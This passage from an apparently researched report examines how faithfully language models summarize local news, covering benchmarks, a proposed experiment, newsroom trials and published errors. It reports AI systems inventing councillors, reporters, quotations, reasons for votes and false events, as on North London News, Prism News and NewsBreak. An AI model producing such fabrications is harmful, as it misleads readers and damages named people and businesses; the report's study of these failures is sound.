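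*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a second Vectara leaderboard. Its judge is a language model that first reads other models' responses to the same source, with the errors people marked in them. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that the judge's verdicts agree with human verdicts much more closely than those of specially trained detectors, the kind the main leaderboard uses.

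The rates below are not comparable with one another, because they count different things.

| Test | What the rate counts | A low rate | A high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGray | Sentences that people judged unfaithful | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3% | Qwen3-8B, 32% |
| Vectara's main leaderboard | Summaries that a detector flagged | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 13.6% |
| Span-level study, CNN and Daily Mail | Summaries labelled unfaithful | Llama 3.1 8B, 17% | Llama 3.2 1B, 64% |

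A small rate per sentence can mean a large rate per summary. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. If 6 percent of sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one is

$$1 - 0.94^5 \approx 27\%$$

Treating errors as independent is a reasonable approximation here, because Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence was a weak predictor of whether the next would contain one. But some documents may cause more errors than others, which would concentrate the errors in fewer summaries.

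All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The rates therefore give a rough idea of the scale of the problem but don't show how well the models a newsroom would choose today perform.

Studies also disagree on what kind of error is most common. In VeriGray, about four fifths of unfaithful sentences were Fabricated and the rest contradicted the source. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that unsupported additions made up 95 percent of errors in summaries of whole books. But HALoGEN attributed only 17 percent of errors to outside facts.

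Part of the disagreement is probably about labels. A VeriGray article says five holes-in-one on a single day equalled a record, but one summary says Camilo Villegas tied the record with his two. Ding and colleagues class this as Fabricated, but the error is probably just a misreading of the article. A high share of "fabricated" sentences is therefore weak evidence that models draw on prior knowledge.

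### Whose stories the tests contain

Neither VeriGray nor Vectara reports how many of its documents concern little-known people. The examples Ding and colleagues print are about subjects such as the golfer Jack Nicklaus, the fighter Conor McGregor and a Russian jet shot down in 2015.

Vectara keeps its articles private, partly so that developers can't train models on them. It lists ten categories, including politics, education and sports, but not local news. Some of the politics articles may be about town councils, but outsiders can't tell. One of the two texts Vectara publishes comes from the manual for a signal-processing chip, which may be as unfamiliar to a model as a village notice. Models made more errors on complex texts like this one than on simple ones, but the difficulty of the material could explain that even if obscurity had no effect.

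The tests also tend to exclude thin sources. Ding and colleagues removed any document less than twice as long as its summary, to drop items written for a different task. That rule would exclude the 70-word notice from Little Aldersby if a model summarized it in 40 words.

Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, tested older models on BBC articles but left out the 114 that were shorter than 100 words, many of them routine police reports. They were using the BBC's own summaries as a reference, and had noticed that the summaries of such articles very often contained facts that the articles lacked. This was a sound reason to exclude them. But the study's finding that all its models' summaries were more consistent with the articles than the BBC's own doesn't cover the articles most like a village notice.

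Vectara's instructions also make padding unlikely. A summary may not exceed 20 percent of the source's length, which would allow 14 words for the Little Aldersby notice. A model may also decline to summarize a text with too little content without this counting as an error. If the fourth view is right, a newsroom that asks for 150 words about the same notice should expect more additions than the leaderboard suggests.

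### Reading about an invented world

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested how well models read documents about people they can't have heard of. The benchmark, RIKER, starts with a database of randomly generated people, companies, properties and dates. A program uses templates rather than a language model to turn the database into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same people recur across documents, so an agent who arranged a lease may also have a staff evaluation. Because the facts exist before the documents do, a program can score every answer without a human or AI judge.

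About half the questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent on a property. Another 40 percent require a model to combine documents, for example to add up rents. The remaining tenth have no answer in the documents, so the model should reply "Unknown" or "N/A". Some of these ask about people or companies that the documents never mention, and others ask for a detail that a particular document omits, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The missing pet deposit resembles Councillor Pettifer's missing first name, but Roig doesn't report separate results for omitted details.

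RIKER's faithfulness score is the share of correct answers to the single-document questions and the probes. Its fabrication rate is the share of probes for which a model made something up. Roig gave models the full set of documents at once, in sets of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. These are the results for five of the 33 models, in percent:

| Model | Faithfulness, 32K | 128K | 200K | Fabrication, 32K | 128K | 200K |
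|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 94.7 | 94.4 | – | 0.0 | 7.9 | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 40.9 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 86.0 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.1 | 78.4 | 71.4 | 28.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.0 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 10.2 | 22.9 | 78.6 |

Roig concludes that most models fabricate more as the documents get longer, but the evidence is mixed. Of the eleven models tested at all three lengths, only four had a higher fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. But the rates at 32,000 tokens are unreliable because they come from only about 11 probes, each asked eight times. From 128,000 tokens (about 30 probes) to 200,000 (about 55), the rate rose for nine of the eleven models, though by half a point or less for two of them.

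In a follow-up with 600 probes, Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate was 19.9 percent. Roig writes that this test used the 128,000-token documents, but a table lists it under 32,000, and the reported token count fits only the shorter length. If the table is right, the 40.9 percent in the main test was largely due to which 11 questions it happened to include.

The benchmark shows that models can read accurately without prior knowledge, as Kandpal and colleagues' tests with Wikipedia passages suggested. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.5 answered 94.8 percent of the single-document questions correctly.

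RIKER also provides evidence against a strong form of the second view, in which a model with no prior knowledge of a subject keeps to the source. The models had no prior knowledge of any of these people, yet at 128,000 tokens their fabrication rates ranged from 7.9 percent for GLM-4.5 to 96.3 percent for Granite-4-Tiny, a small IBM model. Even a model that read the source accurately could fabricate. In the follow-up, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1 percent of the answerable questions correctly but made up answers to 17.3 percent of the probes.

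RIKER can't show whether obscurity raises or lowers fabrication, because it has no matching documents about famous people. It also tests answers to questions, not summaries. Asking for the pet deposit in a lease implies that there is one, and some of RIKER's questions must be answered with only a number. A summary of the lease could leave out pets, so the fabrication rates for summaries are probably lower. Roig tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the documents were tidier than most council papers.

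### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use matched documents in six versions, combining three kinds of name (famous, obscure and invented) with two amounts of detail (full and sparse). The documents would have to describe an event that is plausible for anyone, such as an application to build a music room behind a house, where the applicant could be a famous singer, a little-known resident or an invented person. The model also shouldn't be able to supply details of the event from its training.

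The full version of the document would give everyone's first name, the vote count and the committee's reason. The sparse version would leave these out and add neutral sentences about opening hours or how to comment to keep the length the same. Every request would ask for the same number of words. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two versions could come from their length or from the request.

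*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how replacing names can ruin a text. When the researchers replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with coded placeholders in a question about eclipses, the model had too little information to choose the right answer. When they replaced "Europe" in a question about Nobel laureates, the model answered with a placeholder it had made up. The experiment should therefore use ordinary names, as Ju and colleagues do, and keep any name that the reader needs to understand the event. The famous, obscure and invented names should also suggest the same mix of nationalities, because BART's errors varied so much with the apparent origin of a name.

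Annotators would first check each summary against its source alone, without knowing which version it came from. They should see neutral names instead of the real ones, so that they don't accept a famous person's title because they already know it. A second check would use outside evidence, including phone calls for the obscure people. Liu and colleagues ran similar checks with and without web evidence, keeping the other steps identical. The first check gives the number of additions, $a$, and the second gives the share of them that is true, $t$. For invented people, any specific personal detail that the source doesn't support would count as a fabrication.

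The four views make different predictions:

| View | Famous compared with unknown names | Full compared with sparse sources |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurity brings more fabrication | Similar numbers of additions, but fewer true ones for unknown names | No specific prediction |
| Ignorance keeps a model to the source | Fewer additions and contradictions for unknown names | No specific prediction |
| Familiar patterns replace unfamiliar facts | Errors follow what each name suggests, even when nobody has heard of the person | Errors even where the source gives the fact |
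| Thin sources are to blame | Similar numbers of additions | More additions for sparse sources, whoever the subject is |

Comparing obscure names with invented ones would also test whether a slightly familiar person is riskier than a wholly unknown one, as Anthropic's account of how Claude recognizes names implies. If so, summaries about a real former mayor should contain more additions than summaries about an invented one.

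### How many summaries it would take

Suppose 2 percent of summaries about famous subjects contain a fabrication, and 4 percent of summaries about obscure ones do. With 100 summaries of each kind, the expected counts are two and four. About a quarter of the time, the obscure group would by chance have no more summaries with fabrications than the famous group.

A standard formula gives the number of summaries needed in each group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates:

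$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For 2 and 4 percent,

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.0196 + 0.0384}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140$$

With 1,140 summaries for each of the six versions, the experiment would need about 6,840 per model. If it only compared the three kinds of name, and could combine full and sparse sources, 3,420 would be enough. Testing whether thin sources do more harm to obscure subjects than to famous ones would take more summaries, roughly twice as many per version if that extra harm were also two percentage points.

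The formula assumes that the summaries are independent, so running the same few documents through a model hundreds of times would not satisfy it. Using each document in all six versions could reduce the number needed somewhat, because some documents are harder than others regardless of the names they contain.

Checking all 6,840 summaries once, at three minutes each, would take about 340 hours. An automatic detector would be quicker, but its mistakes would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. The best one that Ding and colleagues tested, GPT-5 with web pages to consult, found 72 percent of unfaithful sentences and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of faithful ones. If it did equally well on whole summaries, it would flag about 6.3 percent of the famous group and 7.7 percent of the obscure one. Distinguishing those rates would take more than 5,000 summaries per group.

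Larger differences are much easier to detect. About 200 summaries per group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. A local newsroom could manage that in a few months, but if the rates were closer to 2 and 4 percent, a trial of that size would probably miss the difference.

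## What local newsroom trials found

Several newsrooms and researchers have tried language models on council meetings, though no published trial appears to compare little-known subjects with famous ones. The trials still show how models perform on real local records and which mistakes editors have learned to look for.

### Short and long summaries of council meetings

In August 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), a magazine about the press, published the most thorough of these tests, *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*. Hilke Schellmann of New York University and a team of academics and journalists had four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro) summarize transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland, Ohio; and Long Beach, New York.

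Three of the team's prompts asked for a summary of about 200 words. One said, "Give me a short summary of this document." Another asked for the key details of the meeting in plain language. The last asked six questions, including who spoke and which items the council approved or denied. The team also did this for summaries of about 500 words. Because a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt, they ran each prompt five times, which made 120 summaries per meeting. They compared these with summaries they had written themselves, scoring accuracy, hallucinations, consistency and how much information each summary kept, among other things.

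The short AI summaries had almost no hallucinations and contained more facts than the human-written ones, and every chatbot except Gemini outperformed the human writers. The long AI summaries had more hallucinations and included only about half the facts in the human versions. CJR advises journalists not to publish long AI summaries and to check the facts in short ones.

A missing fact doesn't make a summary unfaithful. The figure of one half also depends on which facts the human writers chose, so a model that picked different facts from a three-hour meeting would score badly even if it got them all right. The rise in hallucinations is more relevant, but CJR gives no numbers for it. A 500-word summary makes roughly two and a half times as many statements as a 200-word one, so it would contain more errors even if each statement were equally reliable.

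ChatGPT-4o was the most accurate of the four, with fewer than 1 percent of its facts wrong or hallucinated. That rate is per fact, so if a 200-word summary contains 30 facts, a 1 percent error rate would still put at least one error in about a quarter of summaries.

The simplest prompt produced the most accurate short summaries. Schellmann suggests that the specific demands and word limits in the other prompts may have caused the difference. That would fit the fourth view, since a prompt to identify speakers requires names even where the transcript doesn't include them. But the article doesn't list the kinds of error each prompt produced.

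The test had no comparison group of well-known subjects, such as congressional hearings, so it can't show whether the people's obscurity affected the chatbots' performance. Some of them weren't especially obscure, because Cleveland is a large city whose politicians are often in the news. A full transcript is also a much richer source than a village notice.

### Headlines about Pittsburgh's council

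A study of Pittsburgh City Council compared models directly with a journalist, but it measured readers' reactions, not accuracy. Xia's early poster, *LLMs for Extracting Agenda Items from City Council Meetings*, describes the method. The researchers divided meetings by hand into segments, each combining an agenda item with its legislation and the relevant part of the transcript. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote a headline for each segment. Some segments also had a headline from InformUp, a local nonprofit that publishes a weekly article on the council's most important business.

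About 100 people a week saw pairs of headlines and chose the one that provoked a stronger opinion or emotional reaction. A program called TrueSkill ranked the headlines based on these choices. The full study, published in 2026, covers nine meetings and 122 segments. On average, the models' headlines ranked 3.8 places above the journalist's.

The researchers chose this measure because InformUp wants to encourage people to take part in local politics, and earlier research had linked participation to strong feelings. The measure is reasonable for that purpose, but a false headline could score well on it. "Council blocks new homes in old chapel" would probably provoke more feeling than "Parish committee to object to chapel plan", but it would be false, because a parish council can only object and the district decides. The participants saw only the headlines, so they could not notice such an error.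 The study therefore provides no evidence for or against any of the four views.

### Errors of interpretation

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) checked accuracy in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, but on a subject with heavy national coverage. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT (using GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that finds relevant passages and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers.

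The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked every response sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates are 40 percent either way. Overall, 12 of the 40 responses contained a hallucination.

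Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations. That is plausible, but the samples are small. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap of at least this size would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Five of ChatGPT and Gemini's ten faulty responses also came from a single question, which asked for a comparison of a Supreme Court ruling with a *Washington Post* article. Both tools hallucinated every time they answered it.

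The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The tools more often added interpretation that the documents didn't support, such as the claim that an article was "written for a general audience", and seldom invented people or numbers. In one of the more serious cases, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, though the document it cited never said so. Several of the errors included made-up quotations, so the paper's claim that models "don't invent facts" is too generous.

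The tools also presented opinions as facts, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. For example, they turned a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok into a plain statement that TikTok was dangerous.

Leaving out who made a claim could be a serious problem in summaries of local meetings, where much of the record is people's opinions. Suppose a resident tells the Little Aldersby committee that the chapel roof is unsafe, and a summary says, "The chapel roof is unsafe." The summary has added an unsupported claim without adding a new name, number or event, so an editor who checks only names and votes would miss the error. Readers can check a sweeping claim about TikTok against other coverage, but the summary may be the only thing anyone publishes about the roof.

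### How working services check names and votes

Some services began with almost no checking. Civic Sunlight, which two friends founded in Maine in 2024, uses models to turn recordings of council meetings into email newsletters. According to CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025), the newsletters covered about twenty towns and had no human-written text, though each item linked to the relevant moment in the video.

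One newsletter said that the council in Concord, New Hampshire, had approved funding for a sports field and an activity centre. The council had only discussed the field, and the activity centre had received its funding years earlier. The local newspaper, the *Concord Monitor*, pointed out both mistakes, but a smaller town might have no newspaper to do so.

Tom Cochran, one of the founders, puts the model's accuracy at 90 to 95 percent. He doesn't say what this measures, but if it is the share of correct statements, a newsletter with 20 statements would contain one or two errors. After the early mistakes, the founders made an arrangement with the *Midcoast Villager*, a Maine newspaper, whose reporters use the summaries to decide which meetings to look into. GXpress' *How an AI tool is enabling deeper local news coverage* (2025) describes a similar tool, Assembly, which transcribes and summarizes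 public meetings for reporters at Hearst newspapers. An error in such a summary may waste a reporter's time, but readers won't see it unless the reporter repeats it.

Tim Calabro, who owns and edits the *White River Valley Herald* in Vermont, had trouble finding people to cover evening meetings in the paper's 16 towns, so he began giving the minutes to ChatGPT to summarize, the newspaper Seven Days reported in autumn 2023. He checks each draft against the minutes himself and adds biographical or historical context where the story needs it. He had published about a dozen of these stories by the time of the report. There is no count of his corrections, so the trial shows that the method is practical but not how accurate ChatGPT was.

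Calabro's method handles thin sources sensibly because he supplies missing background himself rather than relying on the model. He also starts from minutes, in which a clerk has already recorded the names and decisions.

Services that start from a recording have a harder job. Nicholas De Leon, who runs Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona in his spare time, checks each AI-written meeting report against a transcript. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026) notes that the transcription software can get Spanish-language names wrong. Comparing the report with the transcript won't catch those errors, but someone who knows the town may. RJI, a journalism institute, interviewed an editor who watches her council's meetings and noticed that a transcript had changed "replatting" (redrawing the boundaries of building lots) to "replanting".

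People struggle with names as well. City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, pays a network of residents to take notes at public meetings. One of them complained that board members often don't say their names, so it's hard to find out who is speaking and how to spell the name. *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) describes a briefing City Bureau created to help. A model drafts it from residents' notes on earlier meetings, with background on the agency and its regular speakers, and editors who know the subject correct it. The resident then attends the meeting and writes the new notes.

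Locunity, a Californian company, reports on public meetings in about 100 jurisdictions. Before each meeting, it gives its model a list of speakers and background on the agency, according to a newsletter about the company by the journalist Ulrike Langer. The most common error is still a misspelled name, such as "Christine" with a K. The system also credits a quotation to the wrong person about one time in ten. An editor checks names, quotations and numbers before publication.

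Quotations are also the main problem at Cleveland.com, where a "rewrite desk" uses a version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) says that both the desk's editor and the reporter check every article. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, says that none of the model's errors has been published. But a journalist who spoke anonymously to Business Report (2026) said that the AI-written stories had few safeguards. Neither account can be verified without published records of the corrections.

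The original reporters can miss errors too. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a *Sacramento Bee* article that a model had adapted from the paper's reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman. One sentence mixed up the accounts of different accusers, and the reporters who had worked on the original story missed the mistake when they reviewed the new version. They presumably knew those accounts far better than a busy editor would know the speakers at a parish meeting.

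### Published error counts

Coastside News, which publishes two local newspapers near San Francisco, is one of the few organizations to have given an error count. Langer says it had published several dozen Locunity reports, one of which had a substantive error. That report contained an arithmetic mistake and a misidentified speaker.

This is encouraging, but the count is too small to establish a rate. If "several dozen" means 40, one faulty report is compatible with a true rate from well under 1 percent to about 13 percent. The figure also comes from the publisher's chief executive, Rich Klein, who has invested in Locunity. He says the paper's checking mostly corrects the spelling of names, and that readers who attended the meetings send in further corrections. A false reason for a vote could therefore go unnoticed if no reader attended the meeting. The count also excludes errors that editors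 fixed before publication, so it measures the model and the editors together.

Outside the United States, the BBC has done the most relevant work. It funds about 150 journalists at regional newspapers, who supply more than 250 stories a day, largely about councils and other public bodies. Many of these stories go unused, partly because rewriting one in the BBC's style can take half an hour. A tool called Style Assist uses a language model to rewrite the stories. In its 2025 pilot, a senior journalist reviewed every story before publication, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025).

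*Accuracy, trust, and style* (Cooper, 2025) describes how the BBC tested the tool. Independent assessors broke 2,400 AI-written sentences into claims and checked whether the source story supported each one. The BBC also compared AI-written sentences with human-written equivalents, looking for hallucinations, false assertions and misquotations.

This is very close to the definition of faithfulness used here. The sample of 2,400 sentences is large enough to measure a 2 percent error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but Cooper gives no error rate. If the BBC published one and ran the same check on 2,400 sentences rewritten from stories about national politics, it could probably detect a difference between rates of 2 percent and 4 percent. This would be weaker evidence than a test with matched documents, but much easier to collect.

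A much larger international study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found that AI assistants routinely misrepresented the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study is less relevant here because the assistants were answering questions about current affairs and had to find their own sources, so their errors could come from a bad search as well as a bad summary.

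The counts from the other trials can't be ranked against one another either, because they measure different things.

| Trial | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CJR test, ChatGPT-4o | Facts that were wrong or hallucinated | Below 1% |
| Hagar and colleagues, three tools | Responses with at least one hallucination | 30% |
| Coastside News | Published reports with a substantive error | 1 in several dozen |
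| Civic Sunlight | The founder's estimate of accuracy | 90–95% |
| BBC Style Assist | Claims in 2,400 sentences that the source did not support | No rate published |

### Evidence for and against the four views

In the CJR test, fewer than 1 percent of the facts in ChatGPT-4o's summaries were wrong or hallucinated. This puts a rough upper limit on the harm that the first view predicts, because even if every unsupported addition about an obscure councillor were false, fabrications would make up less than 1 percent of the facts in similar summaries. The limit applies to one model working from full records, and the model might add more when summarizing a sparse notice.

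The same results give little support to the second view. ChatGPT made few errors about local councils and had a 40 percent error rate on TikTok, but most of that difference comes from the unit of counting. ChatGPT made about six errors in its ten responses about TikTok. If each response contained 40 statements, only 1.5 percent of the statements were wrong. The two tests also used different models and tasks. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), which tested small models on searching collections of documents, found that hallucination varied dramatically with both the model and the collection. A difference between two collections may have nothing to do with how famous the subjects are.

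The Concord newsletter is the best example for the third view. Councils approve most of the spending they vote on, so a model could easily report a discussion as an approval. But it could also have misunderstood the recording, and one newsletter isn't enough to tell which happened. A newsroom could investigate by logging every vote its model gets wrong. Because councils approve far more proposals than they reject, random mistakes should turn approvals into rejections more often than the reverse. If most of the errors were false approvals, that would be strong evidence that the model was following a familiar pattern.

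The CJR test gives some support to the fourth view. It was the only one of these trials that varied the length of summaries of the same documents, and the longer summaries had more hallucinations, as the view predicts. But as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, the documents had plenty of material, so the result is better evidence about length than about thin sources.

The Cleveland desk may come closer to testing thin sources. A copy of a news report in the AI Incident Database says the desk mostly produces short, simple stories about the suburbs, sometimes from a press release and sometimes from a reporter's typed notes and quotations. Business Report mentions that the desk once helped turn a reporter's notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cars into a 600-word article. If the notes were much shorter than that, the fourth view would predict additions in the draft. The reporter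 would be well placed to spot them, but the newsroom hasn't published a comparison of the notes, the first draft and the published article, which would show how many there were.

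## What published errors in automated local news show

In the local newsroom trials, an editor usually checked the text before publication. Many other automated stories appear with little or no checking, so their mistakes become public. Finding the cause of a mistake requires comparing the published text with its source, but reports of errors seldom reproduce both.

Published errors can arise before the model writes any text. Even a faithful summary would mislead readers if software picked the wrong article to summarize, or if the right article was false or out of date.

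### A Connecticut school in north London

In November 2026, a website called London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for older people. The story appeared to come from *Greenwich Time*, a Connecticut newspaper, and to concern the town of Enfield, Connecticut, rather than the north London borough. Tameez (2026) quotes the example from the British trade publication Press Gazette in *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American…*. According to the headline, this was one of several sites to mix up places that share a name.

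The story fits the third view, in which a model replaces an unfamiliar place with a familiar one. The source may have made this easier, because a Connecticut newspaper has little reason to say which state Enfield is in. Even the newspaper's name could have contributed to the error, since Greenwich is also a London borough.

But the mistake could have happened before any model started writing. If the site's software finds articles by searching for the names of London boroughs, it would also find the Connecticut story. The published text would help to settle this. A mention of "Enfield Council" or "the north London borough" would mean that the model had added something, while a plain rewrite of the story would suggest that the search was at fault. Tameez's short item includes neither the text nor a reply from the sites' owners.

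The Seattle newspaper The Stranger reports that an AI-written list in a Washington newspaper also confused two nearby places, the city of Ruston and a waterfront development called Point Ruston. Models have probably read less about Point Ruston than about either Enfield, but the shared word could cause the error even if prior knowledge contributed little.

### Rafael Nadal, Brazilian

Apple's iPhones briefly grouped a user's missed news alerts and summarized them in one message. In January 2025, some BBC Sport app users received the summary "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the summary appeared to relate to a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player who is much less well known.

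The word "Brazilian" in the summary is true of Reis da Silva but not of Nadal, so the model apparently kept the nationality from its source and attached a famous name to it. This looks like overshadowing, in which the words "tennis player" prompted the name of one of the players most often described that way.

However, HotHardware's *Apple Intelligence Under Fire For Bungling More News Headlines, Apple Responds* says that the original story also involved Nadal. The BBC's article doesn't mention this or give the wording of the original alert. If Nadal's name was in that alert, or in another alert grouped with it, the model may have merged two people named in its input. That would be a misreading of the source and wouldn't require any prior knowledge. The best-known example of a celebrity replacing a lesser-known person therefore remains ambiguous.

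The same feature made mistakes about prominent people. It announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had only won his semi-final. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) describes how it shortened a headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". In both cases the model reported a step towards an outcome as the outcome itself, much as the Civic Sunlight newsletter reported a discussion in Concord as an approval. Willison understood the feature to use a model with 3 billion parameters that runs on the phone, so it is a poor guide to how the much larger models available to newsrooms perform.

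The BBC first complained to Apple in December 2024. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to clarify AI's role in the summaries. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple then suspended them for news and entertainment apps and said it was "working on improvements".

### Councillors and reporters who were not there

Another site, North London News, provides clearer evidence that a model added people to stories as it rewrote them. Tobitt, in *London news website publishes misleading ‘AI-generated fiction’*, found that its articles appeared to be reworked from real outlets such as the *Barnet Post* and MyLondon. One article reported that Barnet Council had rejected a plan for 1,485 homes. Tobitt checked the people and publications it named:

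| In the article | What Tobitt found |
|---|---|
| Councillor Sury Kathri, chair of the planning committee | Sury Khatri stopped being a councillor several years ago |
| Councillor Rebecca Challice, vice-chair | She is a councillor in Hertsmere, a different district |
| Jane Doe of *Barnet Times* | No such reporter |
| John Smith of *Finchley Press* | The publication no longer exists |
| Tom Harris of *London Borough News* | Neither the reporter nor the publication exists |

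"Jane Doe" and "John Smith" are stock names for unidentified people, so the model was probably following a pattern. The Khatri error is different because he really was a Barnet councillor. A model could have learned his name from old articles and used it as if he still held office, as PEGASUS did when it called President Biden "Vice President". Anthropic's research also implies a higher risk for slightly known people like him. But the site's software could also have given the model an old web page, in which case the error didn't come from the model's memory.

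The site also mistakenly published part of a model's reply in an article about a housing plan for East Finchley. The reply described the planned report as one "with detailed attributions and a neutral tone", so the instructions had presumably asked for attributions. The article then named an East Finchley Residents' Association and its chair, Sarah Johnson, neither of which appears to exist. This is good evidence for the fourth view, since a request for named sources seems to have produced names that weren't in the original reporting. The article also opened with more than 200 words on geopolitical and economic changes in 2025, the kind of generic padding that Belem and colleagues found.

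The *Enfield Dispatch*, one of the newspapers whose stories the site reused, gives a similar account in *How AI is polluting the internet*. It says the site added fake quotes, people, organisations and facts to existing articles. Tobitt tried two email addresses for the site, but one message bounced and the other got no reply.

### Prism News in Michigan

Prism News runs more than 200 AI-generated publications in the United States on hobbies and local news. Its site for Grand Traverse County, Michigan, rewrites two to six local stories a day from other outlets. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) found errors in three of these stories. One placed Traverse City in southwest Michigan, though it is in the northwest of the Lower Peninsula. Another gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county's prosecuting attorney,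 and a third misstated how much Michigan spends on sending children out of state for mental health care.

Traverse City is well known enough that a current model would probably place it correctly if asked, so ignorance is an unlikely cause of the mistake. Local outlets rarely explain where their own city is, so the model most likely added a location for distant readers and got it wrong. If so, a gap in the source led the model to add an unsupported detail about a place it knew.

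The petition error resembles the hardest case in the Little Aldersby notice, a made-up reason for a committee's decision. The model filled a gap if the source gave no reason, and contradicted the source if it did give one. Interlochen Public Radio prints neither the source nor Prism's version, so the error could support either the fourth view or the third.

Prism's illustrations contain more obvious inventions. Its story about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer, came with an AI-generated picture of him overlooking his birds at sunset, but Ezell said he had no structures like the ones shown. An image for a story about flooding showed sheriff's deputies rescuing people in a life raft, which never happened, and other images gave people the wrong race. Every picture needs far more detail than a news story supplies, including details a written summary could leave out, such as what a chicken shed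 looks like. This is an extreme version of the demand described in the fourth view.

Daniel Koren, a co-founder of Prism, turned down repeated requests for an interview and did not answer written questions before the station's deadline. Prism says in its published policy that people supervise each publication as a whole but don't edit individual articles by hand. It also warns that "names can be misspelled, dates can be misordered, and context can be missed". After the station sent corrections, the errors disappeared from the stories.

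### Copying from old or false sources

In June 2026, the *Idaho Statesman* reported that a Boise brewery, Clairvoyant Brewing, was closing. The item appeared in a list that an AI tool had compiled from the newspaper's published articles. The brewery had announced in January that it would close, but in February it said it had reached a deal with its landlord and would stay open. *The Stranger* reports that the *Statesman*'s journalists had covered both announcements accurately.

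If the tool used only the January article, the item may have been entirely faithful to it. The error would then have been the choice of article, and a program that checked the summary against its source would have missed it. Either way, the consequences were serious. Mike Edmondson, a co-owner, said that sales had fallen by 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month, and that people still called every week to ask whether the brewery was open.

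McClatchy, which owns the *Statesman* and about 30 other newspapers, calls these lists "curations". Editors usually review them, but the reporters who wrote the original articles seldom see them before publication. A union member at another McClatchy newspaper, the *Tri-City Herald*, said colleagues had examined dozens of lists and found errors in many. Some lists credited the newspaper with material that local organizations had written to promote themselves.

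McClatchy did not respond to The Stranger. It also did not answer questions from Tech Policy Press about another tool, which summarizes staff articles. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes that tool. A union officer told The Stranger that McClatchy had tentatively agreed in contract talks to label AI-generated content and to have people review anything based on journalists' reporting.

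The news app NewsBreak also says bad sources caused its errors. On Christmas Eve 2023, it published a story about a fatal Christmas Day shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey. According to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, the story said a resident had been found dead at a house on West Broad Street and the county prosecutor's office was investigating. The police called the story "entirely false".

The Reuters investigation *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and ‘writes fiction’* (Pearson, 2024) describes two charities that also suffered from false stories. Food to Power, a food bank in Colorado, had to turn people away on three occasions because NewsBreak had given the wrong times for handing out food. Harvest912, in Pennsylvania, complained about two stories that falsely announced a 24-hour foot-care clinic for homeless people.

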